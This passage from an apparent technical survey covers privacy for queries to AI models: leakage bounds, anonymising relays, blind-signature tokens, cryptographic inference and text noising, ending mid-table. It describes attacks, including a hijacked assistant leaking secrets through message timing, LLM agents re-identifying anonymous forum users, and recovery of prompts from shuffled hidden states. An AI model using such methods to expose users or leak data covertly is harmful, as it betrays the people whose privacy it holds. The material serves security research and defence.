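If the man could work out the patient's drug from the real packets, the same analysis would have to work about as well on the fake ones, because otherwise it would be a test that told them apart. But the fake packets contain nothing beyond *L*(*x*), so he can learn nothing from the real packets that he couldn't have computed from the declared leakage alone. This resembles noninterference with a permitted disclosure, except that the observer's views need only look the same to an efficient test, instead of having identical probabilities.

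A simulation proof does not show whether the declared leakage is harmless, since a system that declared the whole question as leakage would pass. The proof shows that an observer with an ordinary computer can learn no more from the packets than their sizes, times and addresses, and the leakage measures show how much those reveal. In the clinic's example, the sizes alone still let the observer name the topic half the time.

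Cryptographers tend to measure an adversary's success as a difference in probability, whereas maximal leakage uses a ratio. If an observation raises the chance of guessing a password from one in a million to one in a thousand, the difference is less than 0.1 percentage points but the ratio is 1,000. Issa and colleagues prefer the ratio for secrets that are hard to guess.

### Proven limits and successful attacks

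A proven upper bound on leakage means that no observer of a given kind can learn more. The easiest way to get one is to count a channel's possible outputs, because a channel with *m* of them cannot leak more than log *m* bits, whatever happens inside it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this to skills, packages that add abilities to an AI agent. An analyser can work out which outputs an ordinary script can produce, but it can't usefully do this for a language model. The paper therefore places a fixed filter after the model to turn whatever it writes into one of a limited set of messages. Further processing can't add information about the secret, so the size of that set limits the leak even if an attacker controls the prompt.

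The clinic's booking form works the same way, but the proof covers only the outputs the clinic counted. If a hijacked assistant can choose which second of a given minute to send the form, it can convey another log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits to anyone who sees the time.

An attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, because a better attack might recover more information. Wei and colleagues' attack on packet sizes was right 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent by chance. The min-entropy leakage of that traffic was therefore at least log₂(0.776 / 0.02), or 5.3 bits out of a possible 5.6, apart from sampling error. The timing attack alone, which was right 14.4 percent of the time, would have given a lower bound of 2.8 bits.

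Published tests of AI agents mostly produce lower bounds on leakage, even where the result is labelled "leakage". In *SNEAK* (2026), a language model must write a message that an ally who knows a secret word will recognise, without revealing the word to others. An outsider, also a language model, sees the message and a list of candidate words, and the leakage score is the probability the outsider assigns to the secret word. A more capable outsider might assign that word a higher probability.

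*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) tries to extract private data from agents. Systems that retrieve documents tended to leak frequently but only in part. Leakage through tools depended heavily on how much of the tool's activity was visible and on which provider's model the agent used. A low score on this test means that these particular attacks recovered little.

A proof can sometimes give a lower bound on leakage without an attack. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) considers two possible meanings of a message that lead to measurably different traffic. If the network doesn't disturb the traffic enough to erase the difference, the mutual information between the meaning and the observed traffic must be greater than zero, so some leakage is unavoidable. The paper gives a formula for the minimum, which may be tiny.

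An upper bound is much harder to get from recordings. Issa and colleagues proved that nobody can reliably estimate maximal leakage from data without knowing how rare the rarest secret is, and that the number of recordings required grows without limit as that secret gets rarer. Suppose one patient in 100,000 asks about a ninth topic, and its answer has its own packet size. The maximal leakage is then log 5, or 2.3 bits, instead of 2. A researcher who records a thousand conversations has a 99 percent chance of never seeing that topic, and would then report that packet sizes don't single out any rare question.

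## Hiding who sent the request

The clinic's router already hides the clinic from the model host, because the host sees only the router's account, but the router reads everything the clinic sends. Other systems hide the sender without showing the text to any intermediary, and some let a customer pay for a service without telling it who they are.

### A relay that cannot read

A request normally arrives with its sender's network address, and a server can tell that two requests came from the same client if they share a connection. Oblivious HTTP, an Internet standard (RFC 9458), removes both clues by dividing the work between two companies. One runs a relay that passes messages on to a gateway, which decrypts them and is usually run by the company that answers them.

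Thomson and Wood, in *Oblivious HTTP*, set out the steps. If the clinic's model host ran a gateway, they would go like this:

1. The tablet gets the gateway's public key and checks that it is genuine.
2. It encrypts the question so that only the gateway can read it, and sends the result to the relay over TLS.
3. The relay removes the TLS layer, finds an encrypted block inside and forwards it over its own connection, without the tablet's address.
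4. The gateway decrypts the question, gets the model's answer and encrypts it for the tablet.
5. The relay passes the answer back, and the tablet decrypts it.

The tablet sends each request through a relay, which receives the clinic's address but can't read the question. The relay forwards the request to the gateway, which reads the question and receives only the relay's address. The tablet uses fresh encryption keys for every request, so the gateway can't use the keys to link requests.

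The gateway could still give each client a different public key and recognise the client by the key it used. Thomson and Wood therefore require applications to guard against such tracking, for example by checking that many clients receive the same key.

The protocol also doesn't remove clues inside the message. Thomson and Wood say that it helps only applications that carry no state between requests, but a chatbot usually carries it. The app typically sends the whole conversation again with each new message, so the gateway can link every turn. The clinic's assistant also adds the same standing instructions to every question, so the host could group the clinic's questions even if the instructions never mention the clinic's name.

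### If the two operators pool their records

Anyone with the records of both the relay and the gateway can match questions to addresses, so the standard does not allow one company to run both.

Suppose each of the two operators has a 5 percent chance each year of an intruder copying its data. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If one company owns both services and an intruder who enters one can enter the other, the chance rises to 5 percent.

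Two separate companies may fall somewhere in between. They may rent machines from the same cloud provider, run the same faulty software or answer to the same court. The general formula is

P(both) = P(relay) × P(gateway, given relay).

If the relay and the gateway each have a 5 percent risk of a break-in, but a break-in at the relay raises the gateway's risk to 40 percent, the chance of both being broken into is 2 percent. That is eight times the 0.25 percent chance if the two companies' risks were independent.

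Stored records raise the risk because the break-ins no longer have to happen at the same time. Over ten years, each operator has about a 40 percent chance of at least one break-in. If both keep all their records, the chance that thieves get both sets in that time is about 16 percent. If neither keeps any, the thieves have to be inside both in the same year, and the ten-year chance is about 2.5 percent. The clinic can't see how long either operator keeps its records, or whether they share them.

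### Tokens with a blind signature

A relay does little to hide the clinic's identity if the encrypted request contains the clinic's account key. But the host needs proof of payment, which a blind signature can provide. The issuer signs a token without seeing it, so the issuer can later recognise its own signature but can't tell which customer the token was signed for. Privacy Pass is a set of protocols based on this idea.

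In the version that uses RSA, a common form of public-key cryptography, the issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by *N*. The issuer chooses the three numbers so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives the original number back.

1. The client creates a random token and computes a number *m* from it.
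2. It picks a random mask *r* and sends the issuer *m* × *r*ᵉ.
3. The issuer checks the client's account and raises what it received to the power *d*, which gives *m*ᵈ × *r*.
4. The client divides by *r*, leaving the signature *m*ᵈ.
5. Later, the client presents the token and signature anonymously. The service raises the signature to the power *e* and checks that the result is *m*.

Real values of *N* have hundreds of digits, but *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7 show how it works. With *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, the client computes 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer signs 7 and returns 28, which the client divides by *r* to get 14. The signature is valid because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33, and this equals *m*.

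If the client had started with *m* = 13 and *r* = 4, the issuer would also have received 7. For every possible token, some mask would have produced the value the issuer saw, so even an issuer with unlimited computing power could not tell which token it signed. Unlike the separation between relay and gateway, this protection holds even if the issuer and the service share all their records or are the same company.

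The issuer and the service can still guess who sent a request from circumstances such as timing. If only one customer bought a token at three in the morning and someone spent one a minute later, it was probably the same person. An issuer could also identify customers by signing each one's tokens with a different key. Because a client could copy a token, the service has to keep a record of the ones it has already accepted.

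*Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens* (Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient version in which one exchange with the issuer gives the client a "dispenser" that can make up to *k* tokens. Nobody should be able to tell whether two tokens came from the same dispenser, or connect a token to the exchange that created it.

The search engine Kagi uses Privacy Pass to keep paying subscribers' searches from being linked to their accounts, according to Chainbound's *Private API Credits*. An assistant that searched this way would still reveal its query to the search company, but not the clinic's account.

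### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple combines a relay with blind signatures in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for the model on a phone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists "non-targetability" as a requirement, meaning that an attacker should not be able to go after particular users' data. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices to check whether it follows the published design.

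A device first identifies itself to Apple and receives a long-lived token with a blind signature. It then contacts a second service through an outside relay and exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens, also with blind signatures. Each model request carries a one-time token, which Apple's gateway checks. The encrypted part of the request also contains the long-lived token, for the randomly chosen server that runs the model. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, a speaker identified Cloudflare as the relay company.

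Dittmar and colleagues found that the devices do use this protocol, but that the one-time tokens contain an unexpected link to the long-lived token. A number in each one-time token that should be random is instead a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the long-lived token and an extra value called a salt. Anyone with the salt and both tokens can confirm that the tokens belong together, and so tell which requests came from the same device.

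Apple limits the danger by giving all three only to the server that processes the request. However, the device sends the same long-lived token to the processing server with every request, so servers that pooled their records could group a device's requests without the salt. Neither method of grouping requests reveals the user's name.

The researchers' other findings mostly concern Apple's control over access. They could use a "one-time" token between two and five times, use tokens from another Mac, and blank out the long-lived token's signature without the server rejecting it. These flaws might help someone exceed a quota, but they don't identify anyone. The server still reads each request in full, and Apple relies on its hardware and software to ensure the server keeps nothing.

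### Paying for model access

Apple doesn't charge for its service, so one token per request is enough. Commercial hosts charge more for longer answers, so they need a form of payment closer to cash.

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) proposes tokens that hold a number of credits. The issuer can't link a payment to the original purchase or to the same client's other payments. The proposal was still an Internet draft in February 2026.

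*ZK API Usage Credits*, a proposal on a forum for Ethereum researchers, would let a customer deposit money once and then make many anonymous requests. In its example, someone deposits 100 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and sends 500 queries to a model. The host can tell that each query is paid for, but not that the same person paid for all of them.

A commenter replying to *ZK API Usage Credits* objects that, besides the payment, the host sees how long each answer was, how quickly the first token appeared and how fast the rest followed. With enough requests, the commenter argues, a program could group them by user. The host also reads the prompts, which may make this even easier.

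LLM-Tor, a small project with working software, sells credits and signs tokens blindly, so it can't link a token to the customer who bought it. Customers spend the tokens through Tor, a network of volunteer relays that hides their addresses. LLM-Tor forwards their prompts to commercial models without identifying who sent them, but it can still read the prompts.

### Measuring how well a sender is hidden

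The simplest measure of anonymity is the size of the anonymity set. A related standard for published data, *k*-anonymity, requires each person's identifying details to match those of at least *k* − 1 others. If every combination of age group and district in the clinic's records covers at least five patients, the records are 5-anonymous. But if all five patients in one group take lithium, someone who knows that a neighbour is in the group learns that she takes it.

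Counting people also ignores how likely each of them is to be the sender. In 2002, Serjantov and Danezis proposed instead using the Shannon entropy, H, of the probabilities the observer assigns to them. The effective size of the set is then 2ᴴ, the number of equally likely people who would create the same uncertainty. That same year, Díaz and colleagues divided H by its maximum, log₂ *n* for *n* people, to get a score between 0 and 1.

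Suppose that a message came from one of 100 users. The observer gives one of them a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the other 99. The entropy is

0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.5 × log₂ 198 ≈ 4.3 bits,

so the effective set has about 20 people.

| Case | People | Entropy | Effective set | Díaz score | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equally likely | 100 | 6.6 bits | 100 | 1 | 1% |
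| 20 equally likely | 20 | 4.3 bits | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| One at 0.5, 99 others | 100 | 4.3 bits | 20 | 0.65 | 50% |

The observer's first guess is right half the time, even though an effective set of 20 makes the main suspect seem fairly safe. Smith's objection to mutual information, that an average over all the possibilities can hide a very likely one, also applies here. A service that reports entropy should therefore also report the chance of a correct first guess.

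### Delay, dummy messages and chat

A relay that forwards each message immediately gives little protection against someone who can watch both sides of it, because the timing helps them match incoming messages to outgoing ones. Mix networks make this matching harder by sending messages through several relays that shuffle them. They may also delay messages or send dummy ones. Tor also uses several relays, but it avoids long delays and large amounts of extra traffic, which leaves it vulnerable to this matching.

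In 2018, Debajyoti Das and three colleagues proved that a broad class of systems can't avoid a trade-off of this kind. As Purdue University's *Anonymity Trilemma* summarises the result, a system can have at most two of three things: strong anonymity, low delay and low bandwidth overhead. Anonymity is "strong" if the adversary has only a negligible advantage over guessing. The adversary watches the whole network but doesn't interfere with it.

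Kuhn, Kitzing and Strufe (2020), in *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication*, explain the attack behind the proof. The adversary has two suspects, watches both of their connections and also controls the receiver. When a message arrives, the adversary checks who sent anything during the period in which it must have set out. If only one suspect did, that suspect is the sender. If each user sends something, real or dummy, with probability *p* in each round, and the message could have set out in any of *t* rounds, the adversary's advantage is at least

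(1 − *p*)ᵗ.

This is the chance that the other suspect sent nothing in that time. If a chatbot service uses one-second rounds and each user sends one real message a minute, the advantage is about 97 percent with a two-second window and no dummy messages. The table shows what it would take to reduce this lower bound to 1 percent.

| Time window | Messages per user per minute | Dummies per real message |
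|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 54 | 53 |
| 30 seconds | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| 4.6 minutes | 1 | 0 |

Few people would use a chatbot that waited four minutes before passing on a question. Dummy messages are more practical for short questions, but they would have to be as large as real ones. The answers need similar protection.

The result is less discouraging if the adversary has no suspects. Suppose 10,000 people use the service and send messages independently. Even with a two-second window and no dummies, about 330 others will have sent something in the same two seconds. According to the Purdue page, traffic matters as much as the design, since a system that receives a million messages in a millisecond can hide a sender with hardly any delay. *Studying the anonymity trilemma with a discrete-event mix network simulator* (Piotrowska, 2021) presents software for studying how such design choices affect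 three working mix networks, Elixxir, HOPR and Nym.

But a crowd of 330 shrinks quickly over a conversation. If the adversary knows that a second message belongs to the same chat, only about 11 of the 330 will also have sent something when that message was sent. After a third message, probably only the sender will be left. Real users send messages in bursts, so the crowd would shrink somewhat more slowly.

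Kuhn and colleagues point out that some systems in which all users jointly produce each message do better than the 2018 proof allows. In *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (2020), Das, Meiser and colleagues agree that such coordination helps, but they prove a stronger limit that covers every system they know of. Hiding how often each person sends requires even more overhead. Against an adversary who watches the senders and controls the receivers, every other honest user must send at least one dummy message for each message delivered.

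Commercial chat services are likely to choose speed and low cost, which leaves their users with weak anonymity against anyone who can watch both sides of the relay. Thomson and Wood put such traffic analysis outside the scope of Oblivious HTTP. They suggest a relay could delay requests, but only if its users agree or at least know about it. A fast relay still hides the clinic's address from a host that sees only its own traffic.

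### Identifying people from their text

None of these systems changes what the sender wrote. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify people from their writing alone.

So that they could check the answers, the researchers found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They used a model to remove names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of what each user had posted, then gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

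These people had not tried to hide, and the researchers say their edited profiles were much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts. A second test used interviews in which scientists told an AI interviewer about their work. Anthropic had removed some details before publishing them. The agent gave names for 11 of the 33 scientists it tried to identify, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct, though they could not confirm them. This test is closer to the situation of a model host that has one anonymous conversation. However, scientists describe research they have published under their own names, while a patient's prescriptions are not normally on the web.

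For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues divided the attack into four steps. A model extracts revealing details from someone's posts, a search finds the most similar profiles, a stronger model compares the best candidates, and a final step estimates how certain the match is. With 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the attack found 45.1 percent of the true matches at 99 percent precision. An older method based on fixed categories such as employer and city found 0.1 percent.

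A larger crowd gave little extra protection. At 90 percent precision, the attack found 68 percent of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55 percent among 89,000. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that it would find about 45 percent among a million, but this is less certain because they did not test it.

In these tests, everyone had a true match among the candidates. A real attacker may search for many people who aren't there, and any of them could be falsely matched. In a separate test, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into two periods and tried to match the halves. From the results, they estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a version of the attack would still find about 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. Two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart.

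### Linked conversations

The more a person writes under one identity, the easier the match becomes. Lermen and colleagues also compared what Reddit users wrote about films in different communities. At 90 percent precision, the attack matched 3.1 percent of users who mentioned only one film in both places, but 48.1 percent of those who mentioned ten or more.

Linking a user's conversations can greatly narrow down who wrote them. Suppose a service has a million users, and each conversation reveals one fact about its author that is true of a tenth of them. A single conversation leaves 100,000 possible authors. If the facts are independent, six linked conversations leave about one. Real facts overlap (most people who mention a midwife are also pregnant or have recently given birth), so it would usually take more than six.

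Unlinkable tokens keep those six conversations separate only if nothing in their text links them. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may put details from them into new requests. Users can turn this memory off and start a new chat for each subject, but then they have to repeat any background the model needs.

A small model on the user's own device could also rewrite each question before sending it. Lermen and colleagues consider this more suitable for free text than *k*-anonymity, which was designed for databases, but they note that rewritten text can still contain revealing details. The patient's question is hard to anonymise because the answer depends on her medicine and the stage of her pregnancy. The device could remove Thursday's appointment and disguise her writing style, but a technician at the host might still recognise his sister-in-law from the rest.

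## Hiding the content from the machine that processes it

Relays and blind tokens can stop the model host from learning which clinic sent a question, but the host still reads the question. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how a machine can compute on data it can't read, and recent systems do this with language models. Because these systems are slow, other researchers have tried faster methods that scramble the model's internal numbers or alter the text before it leaves the device.

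### Adding and multiplying shared secrets

In secure multiparty computation, several computers work out a result together without any of them seeing the input. Suppose the clinic's tablet wants two servers, run by different companies, to add and multiply the numbers 3 and 2. It splits each number into two shares and sends one to each server. All calculations keep only the last digit, so 3 can be split into 8 and 5, which add up to 13. The tablet picks the first share at random, so neither share reveals anything on its own.

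| Number | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|
| *x* = 3 | 8 | 5 |
| *y* = 2 | 9 | 3 |
| *a* = 4 | 1 | 3 |
| *b* = 7 | 5 | 2 |
| *c* = 8 | 6 | 2 |

To add *x* and *y*, each server adds its own two shares. Server A gets 17 and keeps the last digit, 7, and server B gets 8. The tablet adds 7 and 8 and keeps the last digit, 5.

Multiplication is harder because part of the answer depends on multiplying one server's shares by the other's. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c* (here 4 × 7 = 28, so *c* is 8). The servers receive shares of the triple in advance.

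1. Each server subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*. They exchange the results, 7 and 2, and add them to get *d* = 9, the last digit of *x* − *a*.
2. They do the same with *y* and *b*. The results are 4 and 1, so *e* = 5.
3. Server A computes *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de* from its own shares: 6 + 45 + 5 + 45 = 101, which becomes 1.
4. Server B does the same without the last term: 2 + 18 + 15 = 35, which becomes 5.
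5. The tablet adds 1 and 5 and gets 6, which is 3 × 2.

Both servers see *d* and *e*, but these reveal nothing about *x* and *y* as long as *a* and *b* are random, secret and used only once. If the two companies pool their shares, they can read everything. Privacy also depends on who supplies the triples. Some systems, including SHAFT according to *SecMoE* (2026), rely on a trusted dealer to supply random numbers. If the dealer told server A that *a* is 4, server A could add 4 to *d* and recover *x*.

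### Why the nonlinear steps are slow

A language model mostly multiplies and adds, but between these steps it applies nonlinear functions. Two examples are softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero. Such functions involve exponentials, divisions or comparisons. A server's share doesn't reveal whether the secret number is negative, so the servers need a special protocol for comparisons, or a formula that approximates the function with additions and multiplications.

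Each multiplication that depends on an earlier one requires another exchange of messages. Suppose a model has 32 layers with three nonlinear functions each, every function takes 20 exchanges, and an exchange takes 50 milliseconds. The servers would spend 96 seconds per token waiting for messages.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 cryptographic systems for running transformer models. In ordinary use, multiplying large tables of numbers takes most of the time, but under cryptography the nonlinear functions account for most of the overhead. Designers therefore often change these functions. MPCFormer and SecFormer, for example, replace them with approximations that are easier to compute (summarised in *SharedRequest*, 2026). Only seven of the 62 systems run the original model exactly, so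 a user may get worse answers as well as slower ones.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The tablet encrypts the question with its own key, and the server computes on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the tablet can read. A ciphertext (an encrypted value) can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it, a step called bootstrapping that takes a lot of computation.

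*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) presents a system that writes a whole answer this way while the client stays offline. The researchers tested it with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. On one Nvidia H100, a powerful AI processor, the system took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds to generate each token, so a 50-token answer would take nearly nine hours. Without the researchers' optimisations, each token took 4,715 seconds.

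The client can save the server some work by decrypting and re-encrypting values itself. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) tested this on a model that analyses DNA. The server computed for 5,639 seconds and the client for 956, excluding network time. A version that didn't need the client's help exceeded the memory of an 80 GB graphics card. A clinic's tablet acting as the client would therefore have to stay connected and do about a seventh of the work.

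### Time and traffic for larger models

The table shows figures that Souvik Das and colleagues collected for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and their projections for a 70-billion-parameter model.

| System | Method | Time per token | Traffic per token | Projected time at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB | About 2 minutes |
| PUMA | Three parties | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | 27 minutes |
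| BumbleBee | Two parties, with some homomorphic encryption | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS | Homomorphic encryption | 28 minutes | Not given | 4 hours |

An ordinary 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. The projected times are therefore a thousand to a hundred thousand times longer, though they are extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest model anyone has run under conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024.

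SIGMA's times look better than they should because they exclude the 255 to 419 GB of keys that the dealer must supply for each query. NEXUS gets down to 52 seconds per token only by processing 32 queries together. At PUMA's speed, a 100-token answer to the patient would take about four and a half hours. Cryptography is more practical for small models that only classify text, for example by sorting questions into urgent and routine, and much of the research tests such models.

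It is hard to tell how fast the field is improving. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of 1.3 to 9.8 times over earlier systems that combine multiparty computation with homomorphic encryption. But Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems they examined was directly comparable, and only because one team had reimplemented the other's system. Some comparisons don't involve running the rival system. *Cachemir* (2026), which tests homomorphic encryption on models of up to 8 billion parameters, estimates its rivals' times from the number of operations they need and the average time per operation.

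Forty-nine of the 62 systems also hide the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from the client, which adds computation and communication. If the clinic used a model with public weights, it wouldn't need this protection, and each server could multiply its shares by the weights on its own, without a Beaver triple.

Even a system that hides the content perfectly may leak its size. *FuseFSS* (2026), a two-server system, lists the shapes of the data as leakage in its security proof. Other systems can also reveal the length of the prompt and the number of tokens in the answer, both of which can hint at the topic.

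### When a server breaks the rules

Of the 62 systems, 55 assume honest-but-curious parties, four allow for malicious ones and three are unclear. The distinction matters because a malicious server can make the result wrong. In the multiplication above, if server A reports 8 instead of 7 in the first exchange, both servers use *d* = 0 instead of 9, and the tablet gets 8 instead of 6.

The error equals *y*, so there is no error when *y* is zero. If server A can see whether the tablet received nonsense and asked again, it learns whether *y* was zero. It could learn more by cheating at other steps.

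Protocols with malicious security usually prevent this by attaching a tag to every shared number. The servers hold shares of both *x* and its tag, *k* × *x*, where *k* is a secret key that neither server knows. A server that changes *x* by 1 would also have to change the tag by *k*. It can't do this except by a lucky guess, so a check exposes the change and the computation stops. The tags and checks add computation and network traffic to a system that is already slow. They also don't stop a host from supplying a worse model than the one it advertised.

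With homomorphic encryption, a server that breaks the rules still can't decrypt the question. But it can return a wrong answer, and it may learn something from how the tablet reacts.

### Shuffled internal states

As a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. Hidden states look meaningless to people but aren't encrypted. In 2023, Morris and colleagues trained models to reconstruct text from its embedding and, in a separate paper, from the probabilities a language model assigns to the next token. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) gives the second method an average F1 score of about 0.75, even though the attacker didn't have the model's weights. A 2024 attack on hidden states by Wan and colleagues scored about 0.6.

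Researchers had meanwhile proposed hiding the text by shuffling the numbers in these hidden states. A server can compute the nonlinear functions, which are slow under cryptography, directly on the shuffled numbers. *PermLLM* (2024) reported three seconds per token for a model with 6 billion parameters, but acknowledged that its security rested on a non-standard assumption. *PermLLM* and two similar schemes, *STIP* and *Centaur*, argued that there were too many possible orders for anyone to undo the shuffle. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and the number of ways to arrange them has about 13,000 digits.

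*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that recovers prompts from hidden states almost perfectly. The attacker is one of the servers, follows the protocol and knows the model's weights. The attack works because these models read from left to right, so the first hidden state depends only on the first token:

1. The attacker runs every token in the model's vocabulary through the model and picks the one whose hidden state matches the first state received.
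2. It then tries every token in second place, after the one it has just found, and compares the results with the second state.
3. It continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so recovering a 50-token prompt takes at most 12.8 million attempts instead of 256,000⁵⁰. Using a language model to suggest likely tokens first cut the average to about 100 attempts per token and the time for such a prompt to about two minutes.

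Shuffling the numbers within a hidden state changes their order but not their values. The attacker sorts the numbers in the state it received and compares them with the sorted numbers in each candidate. For example, (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8). If the scheme also shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker compares each candidate with all the remaining states. The attacker never has to find the right shuffle, so the number of possible shuffles doesn't matter.

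Thomas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, using hidden states from six layers of Gemma 2 and six of Llama 3.1. They recovered 99.7 to 100 percent of the prompts perfectly from unshuffled states, and 97.6 to 99.9 percent after shuffling both the numbers and the tokens. They applied the shuffles to the two models' states and did not run the three complete systems. In STIP and Centaur, the server has only a shuffled copy of the weights and lacks the table that turns tokens into numbers. But many models reuse that table at their output, where the server has a shuffled copy. An attacker could also build a table by observing many requests.

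STIP and Centaur also cited a mathematical result that, on average, a shuffled state has a lower statistical correlation with the input than a single number computed from the input with random weights. They concluded that the state revealed very little. But a single number may be enough to identify one token in a list of 256,000, just as a patient number identifies a patient without resembling her. The result also did not account for how each hidden state depends on the tokens before it, which the attack exploits.

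Noise may repair these schemes. The researchers combined shuffling with a little random noise, added to the numbers representing the tokens at the model's input. The overlap between the recovered text and the original fell from 1.00 to 0.07 without a measurable loss of quality. Ten times as much noise cut the model's benchmark score to 6 percent of normal. Noise without shuffling barely helped, and the overlap stayed above 0.9. Thomas and colleagues warn that a better attack might defeat the combination as well.

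### Giving each server some of the words

*Hidden No More* also proposes a defence, which Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cascade*. Cascade divides the tokens among several servers. Each server processes its own tokens, and a second group of servers handles attention, the step in which the model combines information from different tokens. Because Cascade uses neither encryption nor approximations, it is up to 100 times as fast as multiparty computation and needs less than a 150th of the traffic.

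A server that sees only some of the hidden states has to guess all the tokens in the gaps between them. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens and the longest gap requires guessing *g* tokens at once, the search takes up to about *V*ᵍ attempts. For Gemma 2, that is about 66 billion attempts when *g* is 2 and 1.7 × 10¹⁶ when *g* is 3. Thomas and colleagues think the second search is probably infeasible for any attacker.

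Like the attack, this defence assumes honest-but-curious servers that know the weights. It also requires that they not collude. If three servers each hold every third token, any one of them has to guess three tokens at a time, but all three together can read the whole prompt.

Each server can read the tokens it receives, so one of them may see the word "lithium" in the patient's text. The formula for the number of attempts is also based on an attacker who tries tokens in no particular order. If a language model could narrow each missing token to 100 likely candidates, three missing tokens would leave only a million combinations. Stock phrases are therefore easier to recover than the formula implies.

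Newer schemes use other kinds of scrambling. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) mixes the hidden states of different tokens using secret random numbers. If the states followed a normal distribution, infinitely many combinations of states and random numbers could produce the same mixture, but real states have patterns an attacker might learn. The paper therefore tests the scheme against a neural network with about 60 million parameters trained to undo the mixing. A larger network might succeed even if this one fails. Das and colleagues report further severe attacks in 2026 on schemes based on shuffling or splitting models.

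### Noise in the text

The tablet could instead randomly alter the question before sending it, in a way that satisfies local differential privacy. A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε means stronger protection. The information protected depends on which original texts the guarantee compares.

If the guarantee covers one word, the host can't be confident whether that word was "lithium" or "aspirin", but the limit applies only if all the other words stay the same. If it covers the whole message, the host must also have trouble telling the lithium question from one about opening hours. If it covers a user, it must protect everything she sends over a period. By basic composition, an ε of 1 per word becomes 25 for a 25-word question, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 72 billion. For 50 such questions, ε becomes 1,250.

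A small ε makes the question useless. Suppose the tablet has a list of 1,000 drug names and sends either the true one or another picked at random. At an ε of 1, it can send the true name only about three times in 1,000. Sending it half the time requires an ε of about 6.9. Many systems therefore make replacements with similar meanings more likely. A host might then be unable to tell lithium from another psychiatric drug, but it could still rule out an antibiotic.

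The other words can also give the answer away. If the altered question says that the patient takes ibuprofen for bipolar disorder, a reader will suspect that ibuprofen is a replacement. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) tests its rewriting method against an attacker who knows the method and chooses the original word *x* with the highest value of

P(*y* | *x*) × P(*x*),

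where *y* is the word in the altered text. One version of the attacker considers each word separately and another also uses the neighbouring words. Language models are well suited to the second approach because they have learned which words usually occur together. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) studies this weakness in systems that protect single words.

*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) measures how much privacy such methods lose in practice. Its attacker gets an altered text and a list of possible originals, and picks the one with the closest meaning by asking a language model or comparing embeddings. If there are two equally likely originals and the attacker is right 90 percent of the time, the true ε must be at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The designer's ε is an upper limit on the true ε and may be much higher.

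The user's device can recover some of the lost quality. *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) describes an arrangement in which the host answers the altered question and a small model on the device combines that answer with the original question. The same paper warns that a host could use its own model to work out the original question, or steer the conversation so that the user reveals more. In *Can LLMs get help from other LLMs without revealing private information?* (2024), Hartmann, Tran and colleagues let a local model ask a larger one for help while hiding private details, which gave better results than the local model alone on several datasets.

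Another option is to leave the question intact but hide it among dummy prompts, as *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) does. This works only if the dummies are plausible, because a question about lithium would stand out among nine about the weather.

| Method | What the host receives | What it assumes | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
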